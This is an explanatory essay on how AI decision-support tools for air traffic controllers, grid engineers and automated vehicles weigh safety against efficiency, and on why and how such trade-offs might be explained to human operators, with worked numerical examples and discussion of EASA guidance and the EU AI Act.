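# Explaining how AI decision support trades safety against efficiency to human operators

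## Decision support and the trade-off between safety and efficiency

A decision-support system is software that recommends or compares actions while a person makes the decision. That person, the operator, is trained for the job and responsible for the result. Air traffic controllers, power grid engineers and pilots are all operators. The system's advice usually has to balance a safety risk, such as two aircraft coming too close or a power line overloading, against time, cost or effort.

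An en-route controller guides aircraft across a block of airspace, called a sector, and keeps them apart. The distance between two aircraft is their separation, and regulators set a minimum for it. According to the magazine Flying, the minimum for American controllers using radar is 3 to 5 miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Any breach of the minimum is a loss of separation, which is a much milder event than a near-collision. For example, two aircraft that pass 4.8 miles apart where the rule requires 5 have lost separation, but their passengers probably wouldn't notice.

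In 2024 the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, whose airspace includes the skies above the Netherlands, introduced a display that marks the headings and speeds that would bring an aircraft into conflict. The controller can choose any of the others. In *Solution space path planning*, Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) extend this idea with an algorithm that plans a complete conflict-free route. So far they have tested it in simulation, without controllers.

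Power grids pose a similar problem. A line can carry only so much current before it overheats, and engineers have to keep the grid within its limits even if any single element fails. When a forecast shows an overload, they can switch connections, tell power stations to change their output, limit consumption or draw on batteries. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, worked through such cases with grid, rail and air traffic organisations. They found that grid engineers still mostly try out solutions by hand in a simulator, and they describe an industry proposal for an assistant that would recommend actions. Engineers must decide whether to pay now to prevent an overload that may never happen. They also have limited time to decide, because an action that takes 20 minutes to work has to start at least 20 minutes before the line would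 trip.

Each of these jobs has several objectives, which are things the system tries to increase or reduce, such as delay and the risk of losing separation. Software can only handle an objective that someone has expressed as a number, and some of what operators care about is hard to express that way. Controllers, for example, like standard flows, tidy headings and manoeuvres that look natural. According to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), these preferences are extremely difficult to put into a cost function, whereas hard limits such as sector boundaries are easy to write down mathematically. Optimisers therefore often produce routes that meet every stated requirement but look erratic to a controller.

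### Two aircraft and four resolutions

Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude will pass too close to each other unless the controller acts. A decision-support system has found four ways to resolve the conflict. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Resolution | Delay | Probability of losing separation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 s | 2 in 1,000 | 220 |
| B | 60 s | 3 in 10,000 | 90 |
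| C | 150 s | 1 in 10,000 | 160 |
| D | 120 s | 2 in 10,000 | 140 |

The score is the delay plus a weight times the risk, and a lower score is better. The weight sets how much delay the system trades for a given reduction in risk. Here it is 100,000 seconds per loss of separation, so the system accepts about 28 hours of delay, summed over many flights, to prevent one loss. A's score is 20 + 100,000 × 0.002 = 220, and B's is clearly lower.

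A and B tie when 20 + 0.002*w* = 60 + 0.0003*w*, which gives a weight of about 23,500, and B and C tie at 450,000. B is the best option anywhere between those weights, so two people who disagree by a factor of ten about how bad a loss of separation is can still agree on what to do. The best option would be A at a weight of 20,000, though, and C at 500,000.

Weights are easy to misread when the quantities they multiply are not in plain units. In one version of their planner, Zou and colleagues score a route as (1 − *w*) × delay/300 + *w* × 5/separation, with delay in seconds and separation in nautical miles. The 300 is the longest delay they allow, and the 5 is the legal minimum separation. With *w* set to 0.8, the planner would accept up to 200 seconds of delay to widen a gap from 5 miles to 6, but only about 6.5 seconds to widen it from 30 to 31. That seems sensible, since an extra mile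 protects against far more when the gap is small. But an operator could not guess this from the weight alone, and might take 0.8 to mean that separation counts four times as much as delay.

All four resolutions in the table are Pareto-optimal, meaning that none can be improved on one objective without getting worse on the other. Moving from B to A saves time but adds risk, and moving from B to C does the reverse. A fifth resolution with a delay of 130 seconds and a risk of 3 in 10,000 would not be Pareto-optimal. B is just as safe and more than a minute faster, so it would be the better choice under any sensible weighting of delay and risk.

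Choosing among the Pareto-optimal options requires a judgement about how much safety is worth, although finding them does not. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023), a survey of tools for people facing such choices, points out that information is lost when software merges the objectives into one score. A controller who sees only "140" for resolution D cannot tell whether it stands for a slow, safe route or a quick, risky one. But if the software keeps the objectives separate, a problem with five of them can leave the operator hundreds of Pareto-optimal options to choose from. Some tools, including one for grid operators, compromise by offering a handful of strategies.

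### Why no weight selects resolution D

Resolution D is Pareto-optimal, but no weight gives it the best (lowest) score. It scores better than B only at weights above 600,000, and better than C only at weights below 300,000. It comes closest at 450,000, where it scores 210 and B and C both score 195.

On a graph with risk on the horizontal axis and delay on the vertical axis, the straight line from B to C is at 105 seconds at D's level of risk. D, at 120 seconds, lies above it. Minimising a weighted sum of risk and delay amounts to sliding a straight ruler, whose slope is set by the weight, towards the origin until it touches only one point. A point above the line between two others, as D is, is never the last one touched, whatever the weight.

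The mathematics behind this is old and general. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on structural design, restates two results. If every weight is positive, the option with the best weighted score is always Pareto-optimal. But every Pareto-optimal option is guaranteed to be reachable with some set of weights only if the set of achievable outcomes is convex, meaning it has no dents. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) illustrates that when the whole front curves inward, weights reach only its two ends. An engineer who relies on weights without knowing the shape of the front may therefore get extreme recommendations and never learn that compromises existed.

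Choosing between B and C by coin toss gives the same average risk as D, 2 in 10,000, with a shorter average delay of 105 seconds. Over thousands of encounters, this would save time without adding risk, so one could argue that D isn't worth having. But a controller deals with one pair of aircraft at a time, and I doubt many would want to justify a coin toss to an accident investigator.

A constraint, which is a limit that an option must meet to be considered, can select D. Under the rule "least delay with risk at most 1 in 5,000" (2 in 10,000), A and B drop out, and D is chosen because it is faster than C. More generally, *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) notes that moving the limit can recover options in the dents that weighted sums miss, though this takes more computation.

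A limit on risk implies how much time to trade for safety, though people sometimes choose a limit to avoid making that judgment. Going from B to D adds 60 seconds and removes 1 in 10,000 of risk, or 600,000 seconds per loss of separation avoided. Going from D to C adds only 30 seconds and removes another 1 in 10,000, or 300,000 seconds per loss avoided. Whoever set the limit at 1 in 5,000, which selects D, has therefore accepted the first improvement but turned down the second, which achieves the same reduction in risk in half the time. A limit of 1 in 3,000 would select B, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 would select C.

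Limits also exclude options that barely exceed them. A resolution with a 10-second delay and a risk of 2.1 in 10,000 would never reach the controller under this rule, even if the short delay seemed to justify the risk. Still, an auditor can check a limit far more easily than a weight, and a limit holds no matter how much delay it causes. Many designs use both. Zou and colleagues treat the 5-mile minimum as a constraint and apply their weight only to routes that respect it.

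### Strict priority

Another approach is to rank the objectives in strict priority order. The system compares options on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break a tie. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries sort words the same way, by first letter and then by second. With safety ranked first, the answer in the example is C.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) works out what a person has to believe for this ordering to be right. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, assumes continuity. This means that if someone prefers a good outcome to a middling one and the middling one to a disaster, some gamble between the good outcome and the disaster is exactly as attractive to them as the middling outcome. Under the paper's "Safety First" axiom, no such gamble exists, because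 any chance of the disaster, even one in a billion, makes the gamble worse than every safe alternative. Someone who accepts the axiom cannot express their preferences as a single score. They need two numbers, the probability of staying safe and the value of the outcome if all goes well, and the second matters only when the options are equally likely to stay safe.

With estimated probabilities, exact ties hardly ever occur, so the second number hardly ever matters. If the example included a resolution with a delay of 1,500 seconds and a risk of 0.99 in 10,000, it would rank above C under strict priority. The controller would delay an aircraft by an extra 22 minutes to remove a one-in-a-million chance of a loss of separation, or about 43 years of delay per loss avoided. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that strict priority suits only objectives that nobody would trade off, and that such cases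 may be uncommon in practice.

On a short, fixed list of options, a strict ordering and a heavy weight on safety can lead to the same choice, as they do here, where any weight above 450,000 also gives C. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) uses a weighted sum whose weights shrink with priority, so that standard optimisers can approximate the strict ordering. The two methods can differ when a new option is added, because under a fixed weight a long enough delay will outweigh a given gain in safety, while under a strict ordering no delay can.

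Engineers who rank objectives by priority tend to set a level at which the top objective counts as satisfied. The planner for hybrid cars in *Integrated Eco-Driving and Powertrain Optimization for Hybrid Vehicles in Complex Urban Traffic* (2026) first minimises any shortfall from a nominal safety margin, then breaches of lane rules, then discomfort, and only then energy use and lost progress. A separate constraint enforces a minimum gap to other vehicles. Once the car has its nominal margin, the shortfall is zero, so ties become common and lower priorities such as fuel economy can affect the choice of plan. Designers therefore trade safety against efficiency when they choose the nominal margin.

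### Average harm and the worst cases

The scores so far are averages. Delay plus weight times probability is the expected delay of a resolution, counting a loss of separation as 100,000 seconds of delay. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, doubt that averages suit dangerous work, and ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that an autonomous car does not crash on average. Planning for the worst possible outcome is too cautious, because a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage", as they write.

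Between these extremes lies a measure from finance, the conditional value at risk. It is the average cost over some worst share of outcomes, for instance the worst tenth. All three measures are easy to compute for the four resolutions:

| Measure of cost | A | B | C | D | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average over all outcomes | 220 | 90 | 160 | 140 | B |
| Average over the worst tenth | 2,020 | 360 | 250 | 320 | C |
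| Single worst outcome | 100,020 | 100,060 | 100,150 | 100,120 | A |

Every loss of separation falls within the worst tenth of outcomes, so losses are ten times as frequent in that tenth as they are across all outcomes. Considering only that tenth therefore has the same effect as raising the weight from 100,000 to a million, and C ranks first.

The most pessimistic measure, in the bottom row, ranks A first, even though A is the riskiest resolution on the list. All four resolutions could end in a loss of separation, so their worst outcomes differ only in delay, and A has the least. Worst-case planning leads to a cautious choice only when some option rules out the disaster entirely, as leaving the car in the garage rules out a crash.

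The example treats a loss of separation as a yes-or-no event, so none of these rows can show how serious a breach would be. Suppose two resolutions each carry a 2 in 10,000 risk of a breach, but the aircraft pass 4.8 miles apart when the first goes wrong and half a mile apart when the second does. A limit on the probability of a breach treats the two as equal. Majumdar and Pavone criticize such limits in general because they suit events that either happen or don't, and miss differences in how bad the bad outcomes are. The remedy is to let the penalty grow as the distance shrinks, so that the worst-tenth measure can distinguish the two resolutions.

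### Does safety always come first?

*Chapter 2. General Control*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's standing order to air traffic controllers, sets both safety and efficiency as goals. Under the order, the primary purpose of air traffic control is to prevent collisions, and controllers must give first priority to separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts. The order also calls for a "safe, orderly, and expeditious" flow of traffic. Many people in these professions would say that safety always comes first, and the rules can be read that way. But if controllers had to eliminate every risk before considering efficiency, they could not let any traffic through, because a sector is safest when it is empty.

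Automated cars act without waiting for an operator's approval, so someone has to settle the trade-off between safety and efficiency in advance. In *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) observe that driving slowly and yielding to others is typically safer but less efficient. They argue that safety is not a strictly higher priority than efficiency, for two reasons. Customers will accept only so much delay, and a car known for arriving five minutes later than its competitors will lose some of them. Excessive caution can also be dangerous when other drivers don't expect it.

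Experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) held similar views. One said that prioritizing zero risk could mean not moving at all. Another called safety non-negotiable but also warned against needless stops and excessive yielding, which suggests that the expert meant a minimum level of safety, above which some safety can be traded for efficiency. Waymo has faced this trade-off in its driverless taxi business. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, the company's Chris Ludwick confirmed that it was making its cars more assertive and called the change "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco".

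Driving also raises the question of whose safety and time count. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of different road users when it minimises risk. In its view, ethical driving means taking into account the benefits and drawbacks for everyone on the road. Controllers face a similar question whenever they delay one flight to give another more room.

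Better prediction can also improve the trade-off itself. Sunberg and Kochenderfer simulated a car that had to cross a four-lane freeway with three quick lane changes. They compared planners that inferred how aggressive or timid each nearby driver was with simpler planners that did not. Inferring this moved the whole Pareto front, and their best planner typically either halved the rate of unsafe situations, in which any vehicle had to brake hard, or raised the success rate by 50% relative to the simpler planners. A better forecast might therefore supply a resolution that beats B on both safety and efficiency, which is worth checking before anyone argues over weights.

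In air traffic control, the clearest test of whether safety always comes first is the margin that controllers keep above the legal minimum separation. The 5-mile minimum is a constraint, so a controller may not plan a 4-mile gap to save a minute. Above 5 miles, there is no fixed limit. More distance gives more protection against a gust or a late turn, but beyond some point each extra mile adds delay. If safety always came first, controllers would keep widening the gap until they ran out of airspace.

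Zou and colleagues simulated roughly that policy. In scenarios with two aircraft, they raised the weight on separation from 0 to 0.8 and then to 1, where delay no longer counts at all:

| Weight on separation | Mean separation | Mean delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 36 nautical miles | 5 s |
| 0.8 | 43 nautical miles | 23 s |
| 1 | 55 nautical miles | 102 s |

The first step adds about 2.6 seconds of delay per extra mile of separation, and the second about 6.5. The delay per extra mile is much higher with 20 aircraft in the sector. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.8 then adds less than 2 miles of average separation and about a minute of average delay, or some 32 seconds per mile, because aircraft that plan later have to fit around routes already assigned. These are averages across random scenarios, and most of the gaps were already many times the minimum, so going from 43 miles to 55 seems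 very unlikely to prevent any collisions.

The margin that matters is close to the minimum separation. The simulation assumes that aircraft fly exactly as planned, so Zou and colleagues suggest adding a buffer to the minimum. Controllers already add their own buffers, which vary in size. A controller who aims for 8 miles instead of 6 accepts some delay for some added safety, whether or not anyone has specified how much delay a given gain in safety justifies. Even the 5-mile minimum reflects this kind of judgement, since a 10-mile minimum would be safer but would allow fewer aircraft in the same airspace.

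### Transparency and explanation

If every recommendation contains a trade-off, the operator may want to see it. Transparency is how much of the basis for a recommendation the system shows the operator. An explanation answers the question of why the system recommended what it did. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) separates the two partly by time. Display transparency gives a real-time understanding of what a system is doing, while explanations give the reasoning behind a past action or recommendation. Mussi and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining past activity from showing current status.

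In the two-aircraft example, a transparent display might list all four resolutions with their delays, their risks and the weight of 100,000. The controller could use this information to work out why B ranked first. A trade-off explanation saves the controller that work by stating what a recommendation gains and gives up on each objective and why that was judged worth it. For B it could read: "40 seconds slower than A, but the risk falls from 20 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. At the current weight that reduction is worth 170 seconds."

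A display can be transparent without recommending anything, as the one in Maastricht is. A system can also give a fluent explanation while hiding the weight and the rejected options. An algorithm may still confuse a controller even if an engineer can trace its every step. Zou and colleagues therefore claim only that their planner is traceable, and leave whether controllers understand it to future experiments.

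The time available affects whether a live display or an explanation is more useful. The National Academies committee expects operators in fast-moving situations to rely mainly on the live display, with explanations mostly helping them understand the system better for next time. When operators have time to read an explanation before deciding, it can influence the decision directly. A grid engineer planning for tomorrow's peak has that time, but an air traffic controller often doesn't, because a short-term conflict alert typically comes two minutes before the predicted conflict.

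## Why a system should show how it weighs safety against efficiency

Five arguments support showing operators how a system weighs safety against efficiency. For some, a document that controllers read in training would be enough, while others require figures on the screen before the controller decides.

### Weights are value judgements

Flight records can show how often losses of separation happen and how long delays last, but they can't show how much delay should count as equal to one loss. Someone has to choose that weight, which was 100,000 seconds in the two-aircraft example. If the people answerable for an outcome should be able to see and contest the value judgements behind it, they should be able to see and contest the weight.

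Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) defend the first half of this argument in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, which advises American national security agencies. They describe weights as a way of embedding values in a system, such as the weights given to speed and safety in a self-driving vehicle. They write that some person or organisation has to "make a call about the trade". Settings that look purely technical also involve such trade-offs. If a medical system recommends treatment at a lower probability of illness, it misses fewer sick patients but treats more healthy ones. Horvitz and colleagues want developers to document such choices and experts to review them.

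Their advice doesn't settle whether the operator should see that documentation, which is the weakest point in the argument. Controllers are answerable for what happens in their sector, but they don't choose the 5-mile minimum. A control centre would be hard to run if each controller weighed delay against risk differently. One could conclude that the employer and the regulator should set the weight, and that controllers only have to work with it.

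Controllers can benefit from seeing a weight even if they can't set it. They can't change the 5-mile separation minimum, for example, but they all know what it is and can complain if it causes trouble. They can't do that with a hidden weight, even though they may have to answer for its effects. This is a reason to make the weights visible and let controllers challenge them through the organisation. Controllers wouldn't need to adjust the weights on their own screens or read them during live traffic.

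### Agreement can hide different priorities

Suppose the system recommends B without showing any figures, and the controller agrees. B is the best resolution at any weight between about 23,500 and 450,000, so the controller can infer little about the system's priorities from this agreement. The system could be using a weight of 25,000 even though the controller would have chosen 400,000.

In the next conflict, the difference matters. The numbers are again invented:

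| Resolution | Delay | Probability of losing separation | Score at weight 25,000 | Score at weight 400,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | 30 s | 5 in 10,000 | 42.5 | 230 |
| F | 90 s | 1 in 10,000 | 92.5 | 130 |

The system recommends E, but the controller's own priorities favour F. A controller who has learned to trust the system from cases like the first may accept E without realising that another option had a fifth of the risk.

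Systems that weigh safety against efficiency differently often give the same advice, so operators can't infer the weights from the advice alone. Operators who can't see the weights can't tell when the system's priorities differ from their own, and will sometimes accept advice they would have rejected with full information.

Operators will presumably learn something about a system's priorities after a few hundred recommendations, just as controllers learn what a colleague tends to favour without asking for a number. But a recommendation narrows down the weight only for someone who knows which option the system rejected. The choice of B over A implies a weight of at least 23,500, and the choice of E over F implies one of at most 150,000. A controller who sees only "B" and then "E" can't draw either conclusion. Researchers have also tested experimentally whether people notice mismatched priorities.

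### What the operator knows and the software doesn't

Kott, Galaitsi and colleagues (2020), in *Cybertrust*, give an example from computer security. After a cyberattack, software might recommend disabling an application on the affected machine. That could stop the attack but endanger a mission that depends on the application. A human operator would automatically consider the mission, but the software may have no information about it.

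Every model leaves something out, and operators sometimes know what. To judge whether an omission matters, they need to know what the software included. Suppose a storm lies across the route in resolution B, and the detour will add two minutes. If the software's delay estimate leaves out weather, B's true delay is 180 seconds and its score is 210, so D becomes the best option with a score of 140. If the estimate already includes the detour, B is still the best option, and a controller who marks it down for the storm counts the storm twice. A controller who sees only the recommendation can't tell which case applies.

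This argument is weakest in assuming that operators can judge which omissions matter. People can overrate what they know, and anyone who reads a list of factors can find something missing from it. Showing the scores helps operators check whether an omission is large enough to matter. B leads D by 50 points, equivalent to 50 seconds of delay, so an omitted factor that would add only 20 seconds to B's delay can't change the ranking. The controller may still misjudge the size of the omission, but can compare the estimate with B's lead. This argument, unlike the one about value judgements, applies only if the operator gets the information before the decision.

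### Justifying a decision afterwards

If a controller accepts B and the aircraft lose separation, an investigator will ask why the controller accepted it. A good answer has to compare B with the alternatives, such as C, which had a third of the risk but would have taken 90 seconds longer. A controller who never saw that comparison can't give this answer. Saying that the software recommended B is a poor answer, because the controller was free to refuse.

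If the software logged its options, estimates and weights but showed the controller nothing at the time, an investigator could use the log to find out what the software did, but not what the controller's reasons were. If the controller first hears about C the next morning, C played no part in the decision, and a report that cites it is a rationalisation. Logs are still worth keeping, though they help the investigator more than the controller.

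### Making corrections informative

An operator's rejection or change of a recommendation is an override. Suppose the controller overrides B and chooses C. Engineers who want the system to learn from this have several possible readings:

- The controller puts a higher value on safety, with a weight above 450,000.
- The controller thinks B is riskier than the system estimates. At the current weight, C becomes better once B's risk exceeds 1 in 1,000.
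- The controller has seen a storm on B's route.

If the system gives safety more weight because of a storm, it will recommend needless delays on clear days too. A controller who can see the estimates and the weight can say which is wrong.

If the software's data contain whatever distinguishes the cases, a large number of overrides can reveal their causes without anyone having to explain them. But if the data don't include weather, overrides near storms look just like a general preference for safety, and collecting more of them doesn't help. Disclosure doesn't guarantee a useful correction either, because a busy controller may choose C and move on without saying why.

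### What eight controllers wanted explained

These arguments are about what operators ought to want. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) reports what air traffic controllers (ATCOs) said they wanted. The researchers recruited eight licensed controllers online, from four countries on three continents. The controllers had 7.8 years of experience on average, and three were instructors. In video sessions of two to three and a half hours, each controller imagined a busy sector at peak traffic, where an AI system had detected a conflict between two aircraft and proposed turning one and changing the altitude of the other.

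The researchers then went through eleven purposes that an explanation could serve, adapted from a framework for everyday uses of AI such as estimating house prices. For each purpose, they asked whether the controller would accept the advice and whether they would need an explanation. The answers varied widely:

| Purpose or situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Writing a report | 8 of 8 |
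| Explaining the decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Finding out why two similar conflicts led to different advice | 6 of 8 |
| Learning from the system | 6 of 8 |
| Resolving a disagreement with the system | 4 of 8 |
| Improving on the advice | 4 of 8 |
| Balancing several objectives | 4 of 8 |
| Deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar system | 1 of 8, plus 2 on request |
| Already agreeing with the advice | 0 of 8, plus 1 on request |

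The remaining two purposes were checking that the advice was safe and detecting bias, for example if the system kept giving priority to the higher of two aircraft. Fennedy and colleagues report a strong need for explanations that serve both purposes. One controller wanted to know whether such advice reflected "a calculated risk" or was simply unsafe, which is close to asking how much weight the system gives safety relative to efficiency.

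The unanimous result for reports supports the argument about justification, but some of the reasons behind it are less reassuring. Two controllers noted that AI could write a report in a way that protected them, which is a different aim from accuracy. The controllers also tended to rank safety first among the eleven purposes, and reports and communication with supervisors last. The differences in ranking were not statistically significant (p = 0.098), but a test on eight people can easily miss a real difference.

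Half of the controllers wanted an explanation of how the system balanced objectives, the purpose closest to the subject here. The other half either didn't want one or were undecided. The researchers' example was a resolution that might disrupt traffic in another sector, so it didn't directly weigh collision risk against delay. One controller said that there could be too many objectives at once and that an explanation might show them something they had missed. Others objected to the time an explanation would take. Several wanted to control when explanations appeared, whatever their purpose, and one suggested a "Why?" button.

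Almost nobody wanted an explanation when they already agreed with the system. This is understandable, but agreement can hide a mismatch between the controllers' priorities and the system's. A controller who agrees with B has no reason to ask about the weight, and may only find out that it was 25,000 when the system recommends E. Explaining every recommendation would probably annoy controllers, but telling them the weight during their training would take far less of their attention.

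Eight interviews can show that certain needs exist and what reasons experienced people give for them, but not how common those needs are. Even if the eight had been a random sample of all controllers, a need reported by 4 of them would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 16% to 84%, and one reported by all 8 with a share as low as 63%. The controllers were also describing what they would want from an imaginary system, and people can be wrong about what will help them. Fennedy and colleagues call the study preliminary and recommend objective measures in future work.

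### Time, testing and persuasion

The most practical objection is that operators have no time to read explanations. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, largely accepts this in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, seeing no benefit in a real-time explanation when the situation is time-critical. It also points out that operators can learn in training how a system works and then interpret its behaviour, and that an explanation can come after the event. Most of the five arguments still apply when the explanation comes before or after the event. The argument about missing information doesn't, because a controller who learns after the shift that the software ignored the storm can no longer act on it. In a fast-moving conflict, the most a designer can offer may be a few figures beside the recommendation.

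Controllers need more than a strong test record, even though passengers trust autopilots without knowing what the software optimises. A record is good or bad only relative to some view of the trade-off between safety and efficiency. Over 10,000 encounters like the one in the example, a system that always chose B would cause about 3 losses of separation and an average delay of 60 seconds, while one that always chose C would cause about 1 loss and an average delay of 150 seconds. Testing can establish these figures very precisely without showing which system is better.

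Still, test results that report both figures are a form of disclosure. They may be more informative than a stated weight, because they show how the system behaves when its estimates are imperfect. They are less helpful to an operator handling one particular pair of aircraft and a storm that the tests didn't include. Horvitz and colleagues warn that performance figures are statistics over many cases and change with settings and workloads.

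Explanations can persuade people as well as inform them. Comparing B with the much riskier A makes B sound cautious. Describing B as 90 seconds faster than C but with three times the risk is just as accurate and makes B sound reckless. Whoever chooses the comparison can therefore influence the decision without stating anything false. The danger is greatest if developers judge explanations by how often operators accept the advice.

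Explanations don't always have this effect. Fennedy and colleagues report that one European project varied how much information controllers saw and found no main effect on measures that included acceptance. But the risk is a good reason to show the same figures in the same format every time, including the nearest safer and faster alternatives, instead of having the software generate the most persuasive argument for its advice.

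### Could explanations hold the software back?

Kott and colleagues object that software could lose the abilities that made it worth having if it may recommend only what it can explain. Some computations are too complex for people to follow, and game-playing programs sometimes beat humans because they depart from human strategies. They add that if the AI is right more often than the person under the same conditions, a person who disagrees with it should, on average, follow it.

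When an operator and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is right, so the one with the better overall record must also be right in more of the disagreements. Suppose they disagree 100 times and the AI is right in 70 of those cases. An operator who always follows the AI will be right 70 times. But an operator who spots 20 of the AI's 30 mistakes and wrongly rejects 5 pieces of good advice will be right 85 times. Showing what the system weighed is worthwhile if it helps operators reject bad advice, but harmful if it mostly leads them to reject good advice.

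The claim also assumes that there is a right answer. In the two-aircraft example, the right choice is B at a weight of 100,000 but C at 500,000. The system may estimate risk far better than any controller, but this doesn't make its weight more correct.

The concern about lost abilities depends on what the software has to explain. A controller can understand that B adds 60 seconds and carries a risk of 3 in 10,000 without following the search that found B. Kott and colleagues seem to agree. They would let users change the inputs and watch how the recommendation responds, and they suggest using decision analysis, including weighted sums like the one in the example, to display trade-offs. They also concede that AI may fail to account for the decision maker's values. They object to explaining the internal computation, and that objection doesn't affect most of the case for showing the trade-off.

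The objection still partly holds, because some software learns directly from examples of past decisions and contains no explicit weight to display. A designer who has to show one may need to use a different, perhaps less capable method, or estimate the weight from the system's behaviour and accept that the estimate could be wrong.

### What European guidance and law require

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Its 2024 concept paper distinguishes the explanations that end users need from those that developers and investigators need. EASA asks for end-user explanations once a system acts as an assistant, for instance by recommending a diversion airport. It considers the existing design rules sufficient for tools that only enhance what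 a pilot or controller sees.

Under EASA's guidance, an explanation is relevant if it helps the user judge whether the recommendation is appropriate. EASA's examples of what to include are the weight of each factor and any trade-off between operational needs, economic needs and risk. Such trade-offs "could be part of the explanation when needed", so explaining them is permitted but not required. EASA does ask developers to let users get an explanation or further detail on request.

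The EU's AI Act sets binding requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover its capabilities and limitations. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely on its output too readily), and disregard or override that output.

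*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance. Neither article mentions weights or trade-offs between objectives. The closest provision is Annex IV, which requires the technical documentation to state what the system is designed to optimise for and how relevant its different parameters are. That documentation is for regulators, and the annex doesn't require anyone to show it to operators.

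The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which left Articles 13 and 14 unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI that serves as a safety component in the electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

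The amendments also clarify that software used only for purposes such as efficiency or performance optimisation isn't a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A grid assistant that recommends actions to prevent dangerous overloads would probably count as a safety component, but one that only looks for cheaper ways to run an already secure grid might not. Companies will have little detailed guidance on compliance for now. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it deals with quality management.

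Articles 13 and 14 don't bind aviation systems directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components, and the Digital Omnibus extended this duty to more parts of aviation law. EASA published draft specifications for this purpose in November 2025. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add them to the rules for each aviation domain. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA still described both the first specifications and a new issue of its concept paper as proposals. Air traffic controllers therefore can't yet rely on either text for a legal right to see how their software weighs safety against delay.

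## Explaining a recommendation by comparing it with rejected alternatives

A contrastive explanation says why a system recommended one option instead of a named alternative. Philosophers call the recommended option the fact and the alternative the foil. People often leave the foil out of their question, although the right answer depends on it. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) retell the story of Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and answered, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks instead of other places, but not why he was a robber. A controller who asks "Why B?" may want to know why an aircraft should accept a 60-second delay, which makes A the foil, or why the risk can't be lower, which makes C the foil.

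In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) warn that people often confuse contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones, which describe what changes to the inputs would change the output. For example, "C is safer than B, but not by enough to justify another 90 seconds" is contrastive, while "The system would have recommended D if B's risk had been above 8 in 10,000" is counterfactual.

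### Which alternatives are worth showing

A useful alternative for comparison has to be better than the recommendation on at least one objective, so that the operator gives something up by rejecting it. Most rejected options would make poor comparisons. If an option is worse than the recommendation on every objective, comparing the two shows no trade-off.

The rejected alternative should also be Pareto-optimal, or the comparison will exaggerate how much of one goal must be given up to improve the other. Suppose the system had also found a resolution with a delay of 30 seconds and a risk of 25 in 10,000. It is faster than B, but A is both faster and safer than it. Comparing it with B would suggest that saving 30 seconds raises the risk by 22 in 10,000, when A saves 40 seconds and raises it by only 17 in 10,000.

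Many alternatives can pass both tests, so the software needs a rule for picking a few.

### From a plan to a sentence

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents such a rule. Its example is a robot that drives through a building and tries to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and keep out of people's way.

The designer first expresses each objective in terms that users understand. The software reports travel time in minutes and safety as an expected number of collisions. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the software plans with penalty points but describes a route to users as, for example, "somewhat intrusive" at two locations. It could also describe how tidy a route is, which matters to controllers, by reporting something like the number of turns.

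The software then calculates the plan's expected result on each objective. The planner uses a Markov decision process, a model in which each action can lead to several situations with known probabilities. It minimises a weighted sum of the objectives, like the score in the two-aircraft example, but also keeps a separate total for each objective.

Next, the software takes each objective in turn and looks for a plan that improves it by a set amount at the least cost to the others. For objective *i*, it solves this problem:

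> minimise the sum of *k*ⱼ × *J*ⱼ over every objective *j* other than *i*
>
> subject to *J*ᵢ ≤ *J*ᵢ(recommended plan) − *δ*ᵢ

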